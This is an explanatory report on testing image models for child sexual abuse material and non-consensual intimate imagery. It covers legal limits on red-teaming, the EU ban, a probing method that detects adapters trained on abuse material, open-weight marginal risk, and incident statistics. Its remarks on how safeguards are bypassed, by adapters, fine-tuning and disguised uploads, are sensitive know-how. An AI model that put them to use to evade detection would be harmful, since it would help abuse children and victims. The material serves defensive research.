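In September 2025, US federal law did not protect companies or researchers who tested models for CSAM, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was the only group with federal authority to handle the material. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their own laws, but these exemptions are no defence against a federal charge. In 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues still described attempting such tests as unlawful.

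These limits slow even specialists. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to store and review the images. A senior engineer told Mithani that Thorn would do more adversarial testing itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

Meta, Microsoft, CivitAI and other companies promised in 2024 to follow Thorn's safety principles, which include adversarial testing for AI-generated CSAM. Few of them discuss this testing publicly. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. So when a developer reports no problems, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested thoroughly, cautiously or not at all.

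Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford and co-author of a July 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM, proposes that Congress pass a short, narrow safe-harbour law letting technology companies test their models without fear of prosecution. The Department of Justice could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it exempted good-faith security research from hacking charges in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a law, but a later administration could withdraw it. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts this would work on a large scale.

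The main objection to a legal exemption for safety testers is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would make the exemption harder to abuse but leave out independent researchers, whose work matters most for open-weight models. Nobody is likely to hire a tester for a modified model that an anonymous user uploaded, or for one whose developer has no interest in the results.

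Pfefferkorn has also met resistance in Congress from people who see a safe harbour for testing as a favour to big technology companies. It would remove a reason not to test, but it would not require any company to test or to publish its findings.

### Authorised testing in Britain

British law bans the creation and possession of CSAM in every context, so even child-protection organisations cannot directly test whether models can produce it. Legislation introduced in November 2025 would let ministers authorise a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities, to run these tests.

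The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to shape the legislation, said it would work with the Home Office on the conditions and consult industry, child-safety organisations, the police and academics. The conditions are meant to stop sensitive material from leaking, set clear limits on what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. The institute presented the scheme as still to come, naming no authorised organisation, giving no date for the first tests and leaving the detailed conditions to the consultation.

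Authorising testers by name makes it harder for an offender to pass as one, and it could include charities that have no contract with a developer. However, a few organisations might have the capacity to examine every major image model before its release, but not every adapter. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that CivitAI alone has reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month.

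The UK AI Security Institute also warns that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run themselves. For such models, the time it takes to modify them (t1) matters most. Authorised testers could measure t1 only if the conditions allowed them to fine-tune models as well as send requests.

Alongside this announcement, the UK AI Security Institute and Thorn published a voluntary safety protocol for developers, model-sharing platforms and other intermediaries. It offers guidance on acting on test results and managing risks that formal tests do not cover. Developers should make models harder to prompt or adapt for CSAM, while platforms can use monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse. The protocol also lists unsolved technical problems, including how to reliably detect CSAM in training data.

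### The European Union's ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibited practices to the AI Act, the union's main law on artificial intelligence. The union adopted it in July, half a year after the Grok episode. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new wording:

- Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent.
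- Article 5(1)(bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, as a 2011 directive defines it, unless a "without right" defence applies under national law.

The ban applies differently to providers, who put a system on the market or into service, and deployers, who use it. A provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. A provider also breaks the law if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so generating an image by accident is not a violation.

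The regulation's recitals (the numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose) list possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider has to consider foreseeable ways of bypassing them, and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

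The ban on intimate imagery is narrower than many definitions of NCII. It does not cover cartoonish depictions, or realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. A swimwear edit of a stranger, the kind of image that Grok produced in large numbers, would normally fall outside the ban. A provider may offer a system intended for intimate images, but it needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A company that hosts such a system could build in this step, but there is no reliable way to enforce it on a downloaded copy.

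The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* sets out a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky explains that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million, but a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000. This makes the threat weakest against small firms that modify models and earn little from them. National authorities and the European Union's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

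The duty to have adequate safeguards applies in all 27 member states, but whether companies may test them depends on national law. The recitals say that the ban should not prevent adversarial testing for compliance where a "without right" defence exists. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international network of hotlines for reporting the material, also says that the defence can cover authorised testing. But the regulation does not create the defence, so a company with the same duty in two countries may be able to test lawfully in only one.

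In June 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed on a revised child abuse directive that addresses AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. They had not formally adopted it when the ban took effect, according to INHOPE.

### Open weights, hosts and modifiers under the ban

The AI Act exempts open-source AI from some of its rules, but not from the bans in Article 5, as the Swedish commentator Alexandersson (2026) notes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*. Under the recitals, when people get around a safeguard, the provider's response has to be reasonable for the system, considering how the provider released it, for example as open source. This suggests that a developer need not repair copies that people have already downloaded, which would be impossible. Preventive safeguards still have to be in place at release, so the ones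 built into the weights matter more.

How strong those safeguards must be depends on the meaning of "significant technical modification", which neither the quoted article nor the recitals define. Switching off a filter in the settings hardly seems significant, while ten hours of retraining by an expert probably is. A ready-made adapter is harder to classify because it changes how the model works, but the user only has to download and load a small file. If loading an adapter counts as significant, the developer may not have to guard against it. Otherwise, the developer needs safeguards that withstand other people's adapters, which no current method can guarantee.

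It is also unclear whether the ban covers publishing weights alone, because Article 5 applies to AI "systems" and a file of weights may be only a model. Alexandersson considers it far from obvious that the rules treat systems and models alike. But the recitals mention open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers expected at least some of those releases to count as systems.

People who modify models can be providers too. Alexandersson reads this as possibly including someone who fine-tunes a lawful open-weight model, or makes an adapter for it, to undress people in images. The forbidden use would then be the intended purpose, so the modifier could not rely on having added a filter. Alexandersson also reads the ban as covering private individuals who use such tools. That is less certain, because the AI Act as adopted in 2024 excluded purely personal, non-professional use from its definition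 of "deployer". National criminal law may cover these individuals anyway.

The new provisions address providers and deployers, and do not mention sites that only store other people's models. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argued in October that the rules should also cover "gateway" sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and that hosts, app stores, payment firms and domain registrars should have their own duties. Gateway pages place a person's biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing tool, and whoever runs one need not operate any AI system. The researchers searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of the members on gateway pages.

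For now, the European Commission is using a different law, the Digital Services Act, to reach intermediaries. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop the spread of nudify apps. None of the four is a model-sharing platform.

The European Commission has also published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before the guidance is final.

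### Fifteen open problems

Legal limits on testing also hold back research that could produce better safeguards. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues) lists 15 open problems and the obstacles researchers face in each. Restrictions on evaluation affect ten of the problems, and restrictions on data affect nine.

| Stage | Open problems | Example of an obstacle |
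|---|---|---|
| Training | Effects of incomplete data cleaning; stopping models from combining risky concepts; resistance to harmful fine-tuning; testers' exposure to abuse images; durable watermarks | Methods that make a model resist harmful training often need examples of that training |
| Release | Detecting harmful requests and outputs; automated assessment of models; standard assessments; openness that does not help offenders; good practice among hobbyists | Detectors have no public benchmark |
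| Maintenance | Finding models modified for abuse; reliably erasing CSAM as a concept; protecting users' pictures from AI editing; preventing misuse of AI agents; judging whether safeguards work | Testing picture protection on images of children raises legal and ethical questions |

Some of these problems would remain even if testing were permitted. Testers would still have to look at disturbing images, which can cause lasting psychological harm. Software can blur the images or automate part of the work, but Kale and colleagues argue that image models still need human testers because unusual requests so often defeat their safeguards. Publishing the results is also risky, because a frank account of a model's weaknesses can lead offenders to that model.

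### Substitutes for direct testing

Most developers therefore rely on indirect tests. Each one requires an assumption about how its result relates to the real capability.

| Substitute | What testers do | What they assume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy concept | Request a harmless combination, such as a child wearing glasses | The model would combine the real concepts about as easily | Safeguards aimed at CSAM do not respond to the proxy |
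| Component tests | Check separately whether the model can depict children and nude adults | A model that can do both can combine them | A safeguard may block only the combination |
| Adult content | Request lawful sexual images of adults | Safeguards treat adult content and CSAM alike | Developers may allow one and block the other |
| Inspection | Examine the model's weights or internal responses | Harmful training leaves a recognisable trace | A model can gain the capability in other ways |

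The glasses test suited Redmiles and Troncoso's study of filtered training data, but it cannot measure how well a model refuses requests for CSAM, because no developer trains a model to refuse pictures of children in glasses. Testers could partly solve this by adding a safeguard against the harmless concept, for example by training a copy of the model to refuse requests for glasses, and then trying to bypass it.

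A proxy overstates how easily a model can be misused if the developer has also removed adult content, because the model can still draw glasses but lacks half of the real combination. It can understate the risk if an offender fine-tunes the model on real abuse images, because the model then doesn't need to combine anything.

Thorn argues for component tests on the grounds that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can also produce sexual images of children. These tests give a sensible warning but measure safeguards poorly, because a safeguard that recognised and blocked the combination could prevent almost all such images without changing the model's score on either component. Low scores do not prove that a model is safe either, since a short round of fine-tuning can restore a missing component.

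Tests on adult content are most useful when a developer intends to block all nudity. If skilled testers rarely obtain any, that is some evidence that the sexual half of the combination is hard to produce. If the developer allows adult content, a high success rate only confirms that the product works as intended. The tests also require lawful, consensual pictures, and testers may not know whether the people in a public collection agreed to be included. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledged that their adult collections might contain NCII and said they would delete the collections, and the adapters trained on them, when they published their work.

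Inspection doesn't require sending requests to the model. An earlier method could audit an adapter without generating images, but it needed a few images of the concept being checked for, so auditors can't use it for CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues designed a method that needs only the adapter and the base model.

### Gaussian probing

An adapter changes a model's internal calculations even when nobody types a request. Suriyakumar and colleagues use this fact to detect adapters that someone has trained on CSAM. Their method, Gaussian probing, has five steps:

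1. Draw many patterns of random noise from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. An image model normally starts from noise of this kind.
2. Attach the adapter to its base model and run the model's noise-removal steps on each pattern, without a text request.
3. Record how selected layers inside the model respond at each step, and never convert the result into an image.
4. Average the responses into a list of numbers that serves as the adapter's fingerprint.
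5. Give the fingerprint to a classifier that has learned from adapters whose training material is known.

In the simplest version, if there are m noise patterns and T steps, and H(j, t) is the model's internal response to pattern j at step t, the fingerprint is

(1 / mT) × Σ H(j, t)

where the sum runs over every pattern and step. Suppose there are two patterns and two steps, and one unit in the model responds with 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. Its entry in the fingerprint is 0.35. The full fingerprint contains many such entries, but far fewer numbers than the model has weights, so a platform can store one for every adapter.

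Searching for the noise patterns that expose harmful adapters most clearly might make the classifier more accurate. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because the search could find patterns that would generate CSAM, and a court might treat the search as intent to generate it.

#### Tests on 2,000 adapters

To see whether the fingerprints reflect content, Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, after using Thorn's software to remove any CSAM. They randomly varied adapter size, training length and other settings so that the classifier could not rely on recognising a typical way of training. They ran the tests on three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev.

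For comparison, they trained another classifier on a compressed version of the adapters' weights. In the harder test, they left one ordinary and one adult picture collection out of the classifiers' training, then tested the classifiers on adapters made from those collections. Both methods did well, with Gaussian probing better for SDXL and the compressed weights better for the other two models.

A further test suggested that the classifier using compressed weights had worked partly by recognising which collection of pictures an adapter was trained on. For those two models, it could tell apart adapters trained on two collections of ordinary pictures. Gaussian probing performed close to chance on that task, but could still distinguish adapters trained on ordinary material from those trained on adult material. For SDXL, it seemed to use information about both the collection and the type of material.

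People who upload harmful adapters will try to disguise them. On CivitAI, adult adapters tended to be larger than ordinary ones and to change the model more. Suriyakumar and colleagues simulated an uploader who hides that difference. They scored each detection method by the chance that it would rate a random adult adapter as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The disguise reduced the score for the compressed weights from 0.920 to 0.832, while the score for Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

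#### Results on real CSAM adapters

Organisations with legal authority to hold CSAM adapters then helped test the method on 126 of them. The researchers never handled abuse images or trained such adapters themselves, and they withheld how the organisations had obtained the adapters. The classifier had to distinguish the CSAM adapters from about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from CivitAI, and it caught all 126. The last column of the table shows the highest miss rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence, if the adapters were a random sample.

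| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The sample was probably not random, because it contained only adapters that the authorities had already found, and better-hidden ones may differ. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the groups can be separated under these conditions, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

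The classifier wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models. The rate was 4.21% for FLUX.1-dev, where security and computing limits allowed only four noise patterns instead of 512. The classifier also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of adult adapters, but some of these flags may have been correct because nobody had confirmed that the adult adapters from CivitAI were free of CSAM.

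Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when harmful files are scarce. If a platform screens 100,000 adapters and 100 of them are CSAM adapters, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 999 wrong flags, and only about one flag in 11 would be correct. At a rate of 4.21%, it would be about one in 43. A reviewer can look at a flagged image but cannot lawfully run a flagged adapter to see what it makes. The platform could instead examine the file's description, sample pictures and uploader, refer the case to an authorised organisation, or refuse every flagged file, including some lawful ones.

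The real CSAM adapters also gave a rare chance to check whether adult content is a good substitute in testing. In the adult tests with held-out picture collections, compressed weights did better than Gaussian probing for two of the three base models. On CSAM adapters they did much worse than Gaussian probing, with scores of 0.68 to 0.87. A platform that chose its method from the adult tests alone could have picked the wrong one. The small number of CSAM adapters explains at least part of the reversal, because compressed weights still contain so many numbers that a classifier needs more examples to learn from them.

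#### What it cannot detect

Gaussian probing estimates whether someone trained an adapter directly on CSAM. It does not assess everything the adapter could help produce, and it does not cover capabilities that arise when people merge models or combine adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues have not shown that it works on complete base models. They tested only one form of disguise, and they ask anyone who finds another to report it privately so they can fix the weakness before it becomes public.

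The method also needs examples of CSAM adapters for each base model, because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each one. Only authorised organisations could hold those adapters. A newly released model has none yet, so platforms may have no classifier for it until offenders have made some.

Screening an adapter takes roughly as much computing per noise pattern as making one picture, so screening 100,000 adapters with 512 patterns each would take about as much as generating 51 million pictures. Fewer patterns may be enough. With four, the classifier still caught every CSAM adapter for FLUX.1-dev, although it wrongly flagged more ordinary ones. A platform or fine-tuning service can screen the adapters that pass through it, but nobody can screen one that its maker keeps on a home computer or shares privately.

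### Intimate imagery and disinformation

A developer can usually test directly for NCII if the people in the test pictures are consenting adults. Without consent, the test itself may be an offence. In England and Wales, a 2025 law made it a crime to create or solicit an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). South Korea also punishes possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfakes with up to three years in prison, so reviewers there could face prosecution as well as the person who sends the request.

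Testers can avoid the question of consent by using a picture of someone who does not exist, as AI Forensics did in the test of Hugging Face's image editors that Stan reported. This shows whether a tool undresses people who look real, but it cannot show whether a safeguard recognises a celebrity or whether the result still resembles the person in the original photograph. Testing those requires volunteers who understand what the testers will make, when they will delete it and who will see it. Whether real or invented, the person in the picture must clearly be an adult, because the test might otherwise produce CSAM.

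Measuring how easily someone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards may mean building a working undressing tool. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gave British police guidance on new offences covering such tools. Researchers who fine-tune a model for a test should find out beforehand whether the offences apply to them, and keep the modified model secure.

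Safeguards against disinformation are easier to test, because writing a false article in private is usually lawful and reading it seldom harms the reviewer. But researchers need an audience to find out whether the text deceives or persuades anyone, and study participants may suspect an attempt to influence them. Releasing the text to an unsuspecting public would be more realistic, but the researchers would then be spreading disinformation that they could not fully retract.

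## What open release adds, and what incident counts can show

A developer may accept that people will misuse its model but argue that publishing the weights does little harm, because those people could make the same material without it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues published a framework for testing such claims. It centres on marginal risk, the extent to which open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. For example, people made fake nudes with photo-editing software long before AI image generators, so some of those they now make with open models would have existed anyway.

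### The framework

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six steps from the way security engineers analyse threats to a computer system. An analyst takes one type of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk: how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as laws, filters and takedown services, and how well they work.
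4. Gather evidence of what open models add to the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked one published study for each of seven types of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. Graphika's study of NCII services, for example, linked their growth to open models but did not compare open models with closed models or Photoshop. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it does not show how much of the danger comes from open models.

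Even a complete analysis would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. The framework provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model, and it cannot cover misuse nobody has foreseen.

### Applying it to the three harms

Kapoor and colleagues worked through all six steps for NCII themselves. The people responsible are mostly individuals and online groups who target public figures or people they know. The risk was already high, since one Telegram bot built on older technology had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open models increased this risk because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned models with others who had no technical skill. New defences looked difficult because many image models run on a phone or laptop, although platforms could remove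 models tailored for abuse. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk.

The one complete study among the seven, on CSAM, found in 2023 that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on offenders' forums. Most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, so there had probably been very little before open models. According to the study, the new images also subjected known victims to further abuse, made more work for moderators and police, and gave offenders a chance to claim that real photographs were synthetic.

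*Societal Risks and Well-Being* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, similarly concludes that open models increase the risk of CSAM and NCII compared with both closed models and older tools, because people can produce so much material so quickly. It attributes most AI-made CSAM and NCII to open models, but notes that the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed one.

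Later evidence supports the conclusion about CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reported in March 2026 that offenders still preferred open models. Members of some dark-web forums warn each other not to use hosted models because they fear the provider could trace them, and some forums ban people who use hosted models. For these offenders, even a hosted model with weak filters is a poor substitute for an open one.

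Most known nudify apps still run on open models, but Grok, a hosted model, has produced sexualised images on a very large scale. How much NCII risk open models add therefore now depends heavily on which closed model they are compared with.

The case that open release adds risk is weakest for disinformation. The study that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. It did not examine whether the propaganda works or what it costs to distribute, which Kapoor and colleagues expected to matter more. NTIA found that experts disagreed about whether open models posed a distinct risk. It thought open models might add little to political deepfakes because closed models could make those too. The reach of operations documented since then has depended far more on existing audiences than on the model, which fits this view. However, open weights let a propagandist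 keep working after being banned from a closed model.

### One release, three baselines

Analysts can agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about its marginal risk, because Kapoor and colleagues allow more than one baseline. Suppose people would make 1,000 fake sexual images a month with photo editors alone. Closed AI models raise the total to 4,000, and existing open models raise it to 50,000. A developer then publishes the weights of a better model, and the total reaches 52,000.

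| Baseline | Images a month at the baseline | Increase by the time of the new release |
|---|---|---|
| Older editing tools | 1,000 | 51,000 |
| Older tools and closed models | 4,000 | 48,000 |
| Everything already available, including open models | 50,000 | 2,000 |

All three increases are correct. The first is the effect of all AI image generators, the second is the effect of all open models, and the third is the effect of this one release. A legislature deciding whether to regulate open models needs the second figure, 48,000, while the developer can truthfully say that its own release added 2,000.

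The developer could have hosted the new model instead of publishing it. If hosting it would have added 300 images a month, then publishing the weights, which added 2,000, led to 1,700 more. But hosting it with safeguards as weak as Grok's were in late December 2025 might have added more images than publishing did. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without examining its defences.

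Small increases can also build up. The 2,000 images are a 4% rise on 50,000. If 24 developers, one after another, each publish a model that adds 4%, the monthly total becomes

50,000 × 1.04^24 ≈ 128,000

Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Each developer could therefore say that its release made little difference, even though the total would have more than doubled.

Marginal risk is even less useful when two models are interchangeable. If people could make the same 10,000 images with either model, withdrawing only one would prevent none of them, so each model's marginal risk would be zero even though withdrawing both would prevent all 10,000. Regulators can avoid this problem by assessing comparable models together or by setting one standard for all. The European Union's ban takes the second approach, since it judges a provider by its own safeguards rather than by how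 much its system adds to the total.

### Whether it is too late for safeguards

The same reasoning underlies what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on new models are pointless because unsafe models already exist. It needs three premises:

1. Unsafe models are public, and nobody can recall them.
2. People who want forbidden material can use those models about as easily as a new one.
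3. The old models are good enough that a new one would offer these people nothing more.

The first premise is true. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who favour cracking down on models tailored for NCII, accept that people will keep misusing models that are already public.

Whether the second is true depends on the person. Kamachee and colleagues cite not only the study of removed piracy links but also research in which some users turned to legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower. Evidence from South Korea supports their point that many perpetrators are young. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, more than 80% of those arrested over a wave of sexual deepfakes there in 2024 were teenagers. Police may catch teenagers more easily than adults, which could inflate that share, but few teenagers are likely to retrain a model themselves.

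Teenagers seldom need technical skill to make these images, because they can use a nudify app. The app's operator can run an old unsafe model, so safeguards built into a new model don't stop the teenager. The fact that many perpetrators are young is therefore a good reason to remove apps and ready-made derivative models. It is a reason to build safeguards into a new model's weights only if app operators want to use that model, which depends on whether it is better than the old ones.

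New video models have been much better than older ones. The first fully synthetic abuse videos that IWF analysts saw, in early 2024, were little more than jerky image sequences, but realistic videos were common by 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that several open video models released that year became popular with offenders immediately, and that nudify tools that had only edited still pictures began to produce sexual videos. Offenders would have had little reason to switch if the old models had been good enough. With Stable Diffusion 2.x, by contrast, most people who wanted sexual images stayed with the older version because the new one was worse at making them.

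Safeguards on new models can limit much of the misuse to the quality older models can produce. The benefit is large for video with sound and several people, which older open models could not produce convincingly. It is smaller for a nude picture of one adult, which those models already produce well, and smallest for propaganda, which small language models already write well enough.

The sceptics have a stronger case about developers who act alone. Suppose ten developers publish comparable video models, and each has a 90% chance of building in adequate safeguards. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or 35%, and one unsafe model may be enough for determined offenders. If a shared legal duty raised each developer's chance to 99%, the chance that all ten models were safe would rise to 90%.

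### The value of openness

Open weights have benefits that counts of abuse don't measure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a hospital or bank can adapt an open model without sending confidential data to another company. Developers can improve a model's performance in languages that its maker neglected, and people outside a few large companies can help decide what a model may say. NTIA adds that open models give small businesses and artists access to AI tools and let civil-rights groups test for discrimination.

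Open release also lets scientists examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, even if a host has retired the model by then. Research on safeguards depends heavily on this access. The tests of concept erasure, filtered training data and Gaussian probing all required models whose weights the researchers could inspect or change.

Restrictions could remove some of these benefits. Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers of open models would find it very hard, if not impossible, to comply with rules that hold them responsible for everything other people do with their models. Such rules could leave the market to a few large hosts. Training Meta's Llama 2 language models would have cost about $6 million in computing alone at early 2024 prices, so many organisations that can adapt an open model could not afford to train their own. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge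 that even staged release, a milder measure, is harder for academics and small developers than for large companies.

Nobody has measured these benefits well. Kapoor and colleagues say that the economic gains are largely undocumented, and that many kinds of research also need the training data, which developers of open models often withhold.

Most of the benefits of open release do not depend on a model's ability to undress real people. A shop that adapts an image model for product photographs does not need it. Safeguards do limit artists who make lawful nudes, and filtering can damage unrelated pictures, such as those of playgrounds, but these losses are much smaller than the loss from giving up open weights. The FLUX.2 results suggest that a developer can publish a competitive image model with safeguards built in. For CSAM and NCII, a duty to build in safeguards is therefore easier to justify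 than a ban on publishing weights.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

Recorded incidents are rising, and campaigners often cite the increase as evidence that AI companies should do more. The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

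That comparison covers only still images, and 2025 was a low year for them. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives the 2025 figure as 4,586, about 1% of all the criminal images the foundation recorded. The foundation found about 7,050 in 2024, so the total for the first half of 2026 was higher than for all of 2025 but lower than for all of 2024.

Measured growth between 2024 and 2025 depends on what is counted. The figures below cover only material realistic enough that British law treats it like photographs.

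| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | About 7,050 | 4,586 | Down 35% |

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) led with the 14% rise. An IWF report published the same day highlighted a 26,385% increase in videos. Both figures are accurate, but the second starts from 13 videos, so it mainly shows that such videos had been rare.

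Analysts told the IWF that some offenders appeared to have moved from still images to video, which would explain why the image count fell as the video count rose. The IWF does not record whether offenders switch formats. It says new open video models may have contributed to the rise in videos, but that the total also depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. One report can cover a page with many files. The average was 37 files per report in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a few large collections could change a year's total.

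The count also depends on whether analysts recognise that an image is synthetic. If N images are in circulation, analysts find a share f of them, and they label a share a of those as AI-generated, the recorded number is

N × f × a

The number of AI-generated images that analysts record depends on how many are in circulation, what share they find and what share of those they label as AI-generated. Suppose 100,000 are in circulation, and analysts find 10% and correctly label 80% of those. They record 8,000. If the number in circulation doubles but greater realism cuts the labelled share to 40%, they still record 8,000. If circulation stays at 100,000 but a wider search finds 20% of the images, they record 16,000. The Internet Watch Foundation labels an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata suggests this, and warns that the true number may be higher. Its 2024 figures also exclude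 a separate study of a dark-web forum. One such study found about half as many images in a single month as the foundation's usual work found in all of 2024.

Reports from victims depend less on how widely analysts search. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software. More children may also have learned that the reporting service exists.

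Surveys suggest a far larger problem than incident counts do. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, in which at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries said that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Surveys can also miss cases, because children may not know about every deepfake or may not want to mention it, but they do not depend on an analyst finding the image.

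### The American reports

Companies and the public report child sexual exploitation to NCMEC through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. That is about a 320-fold increase in two years, but very few of the 2025 reports are known to involve someone who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Minimum number of reports |
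|---|---|
| Amazon's reports of possible CSAM in AI training data | 1,100,000 |
| Other companies' reports of CSAM in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a request in an attempt to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to alter or engage with a CSAM file, without a typed request | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | 3,000 |
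| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how the public came to misunderstand AI-related reports to NCMEC. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for training data, generated images and users' requests. In the first half of 2025, Amazon ticked it on 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports, having used hash matching to scan material it collected for training. Journalists and politicians took the total as evidence of a large amount of AI-generated CSAM, until Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated CSAM. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag uncertain matches, so many of the files were probably not CSAM.

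The increase in 2024 may partly have the same cause. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying it set up this reporting channel in 2024. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on all of them, they made up 46% of the 67,000.

Scanning training data is a safeguard, but a company that scans thoroughly and reports what it finds can appear in these statistics as the largest source of the problem, because companies that don't scan report nothing.

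Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 AI-related reports remain for 2025, still six times the total for 2024. At least 182,000 of them concern users who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM, tried to make it, or used AI on an abuse file. The underlying problem may well be growing quickly, but these figures do not measure how quickly, because the number of companies looking for such behaviour and the methods they use also changed.

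Companies also label few of the AI-generated files they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies marked just over 11,000. A count based on the companies' labels would have missed most of the AI-generated material that NCMEC's staff recognised.

### Why counts rarely identify the model

Few records show which model made an image or how the offender got access to the model. A CyberTipline report names the company that filed it, but that company may be a social network where someone posted the image, not the host of the model. An image file sometimes contains metadata listing the model, software and adapters used to make it, but offenders can remove this.

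The sources also overrepresent different access routes. A company that hosts a model can report its users, but nobody reports a person who runs a model at home until the images reach someone else. CyberTipline reports about users' attempts to make CSAM therefore overrepresent hosted models. IWF analysts read offenders' forums, where they are more likely to find people discussing the open models they run. Someone who relied on only one of these sources could draw the wrong conclusion about whether hosted or open models are the main problem.

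### A study that could attribute harm

To find out how much abuse depends on open weights, researchers would first have to identify the model and access route in a random sample of cases. Seized devices would provide the best evidence, because they may contain the model, its adapters and a history of requests. Hosts could check their logs for a particular image. For a nudify app, researchers would need to record both that a third party ran the model and that its weights were open.

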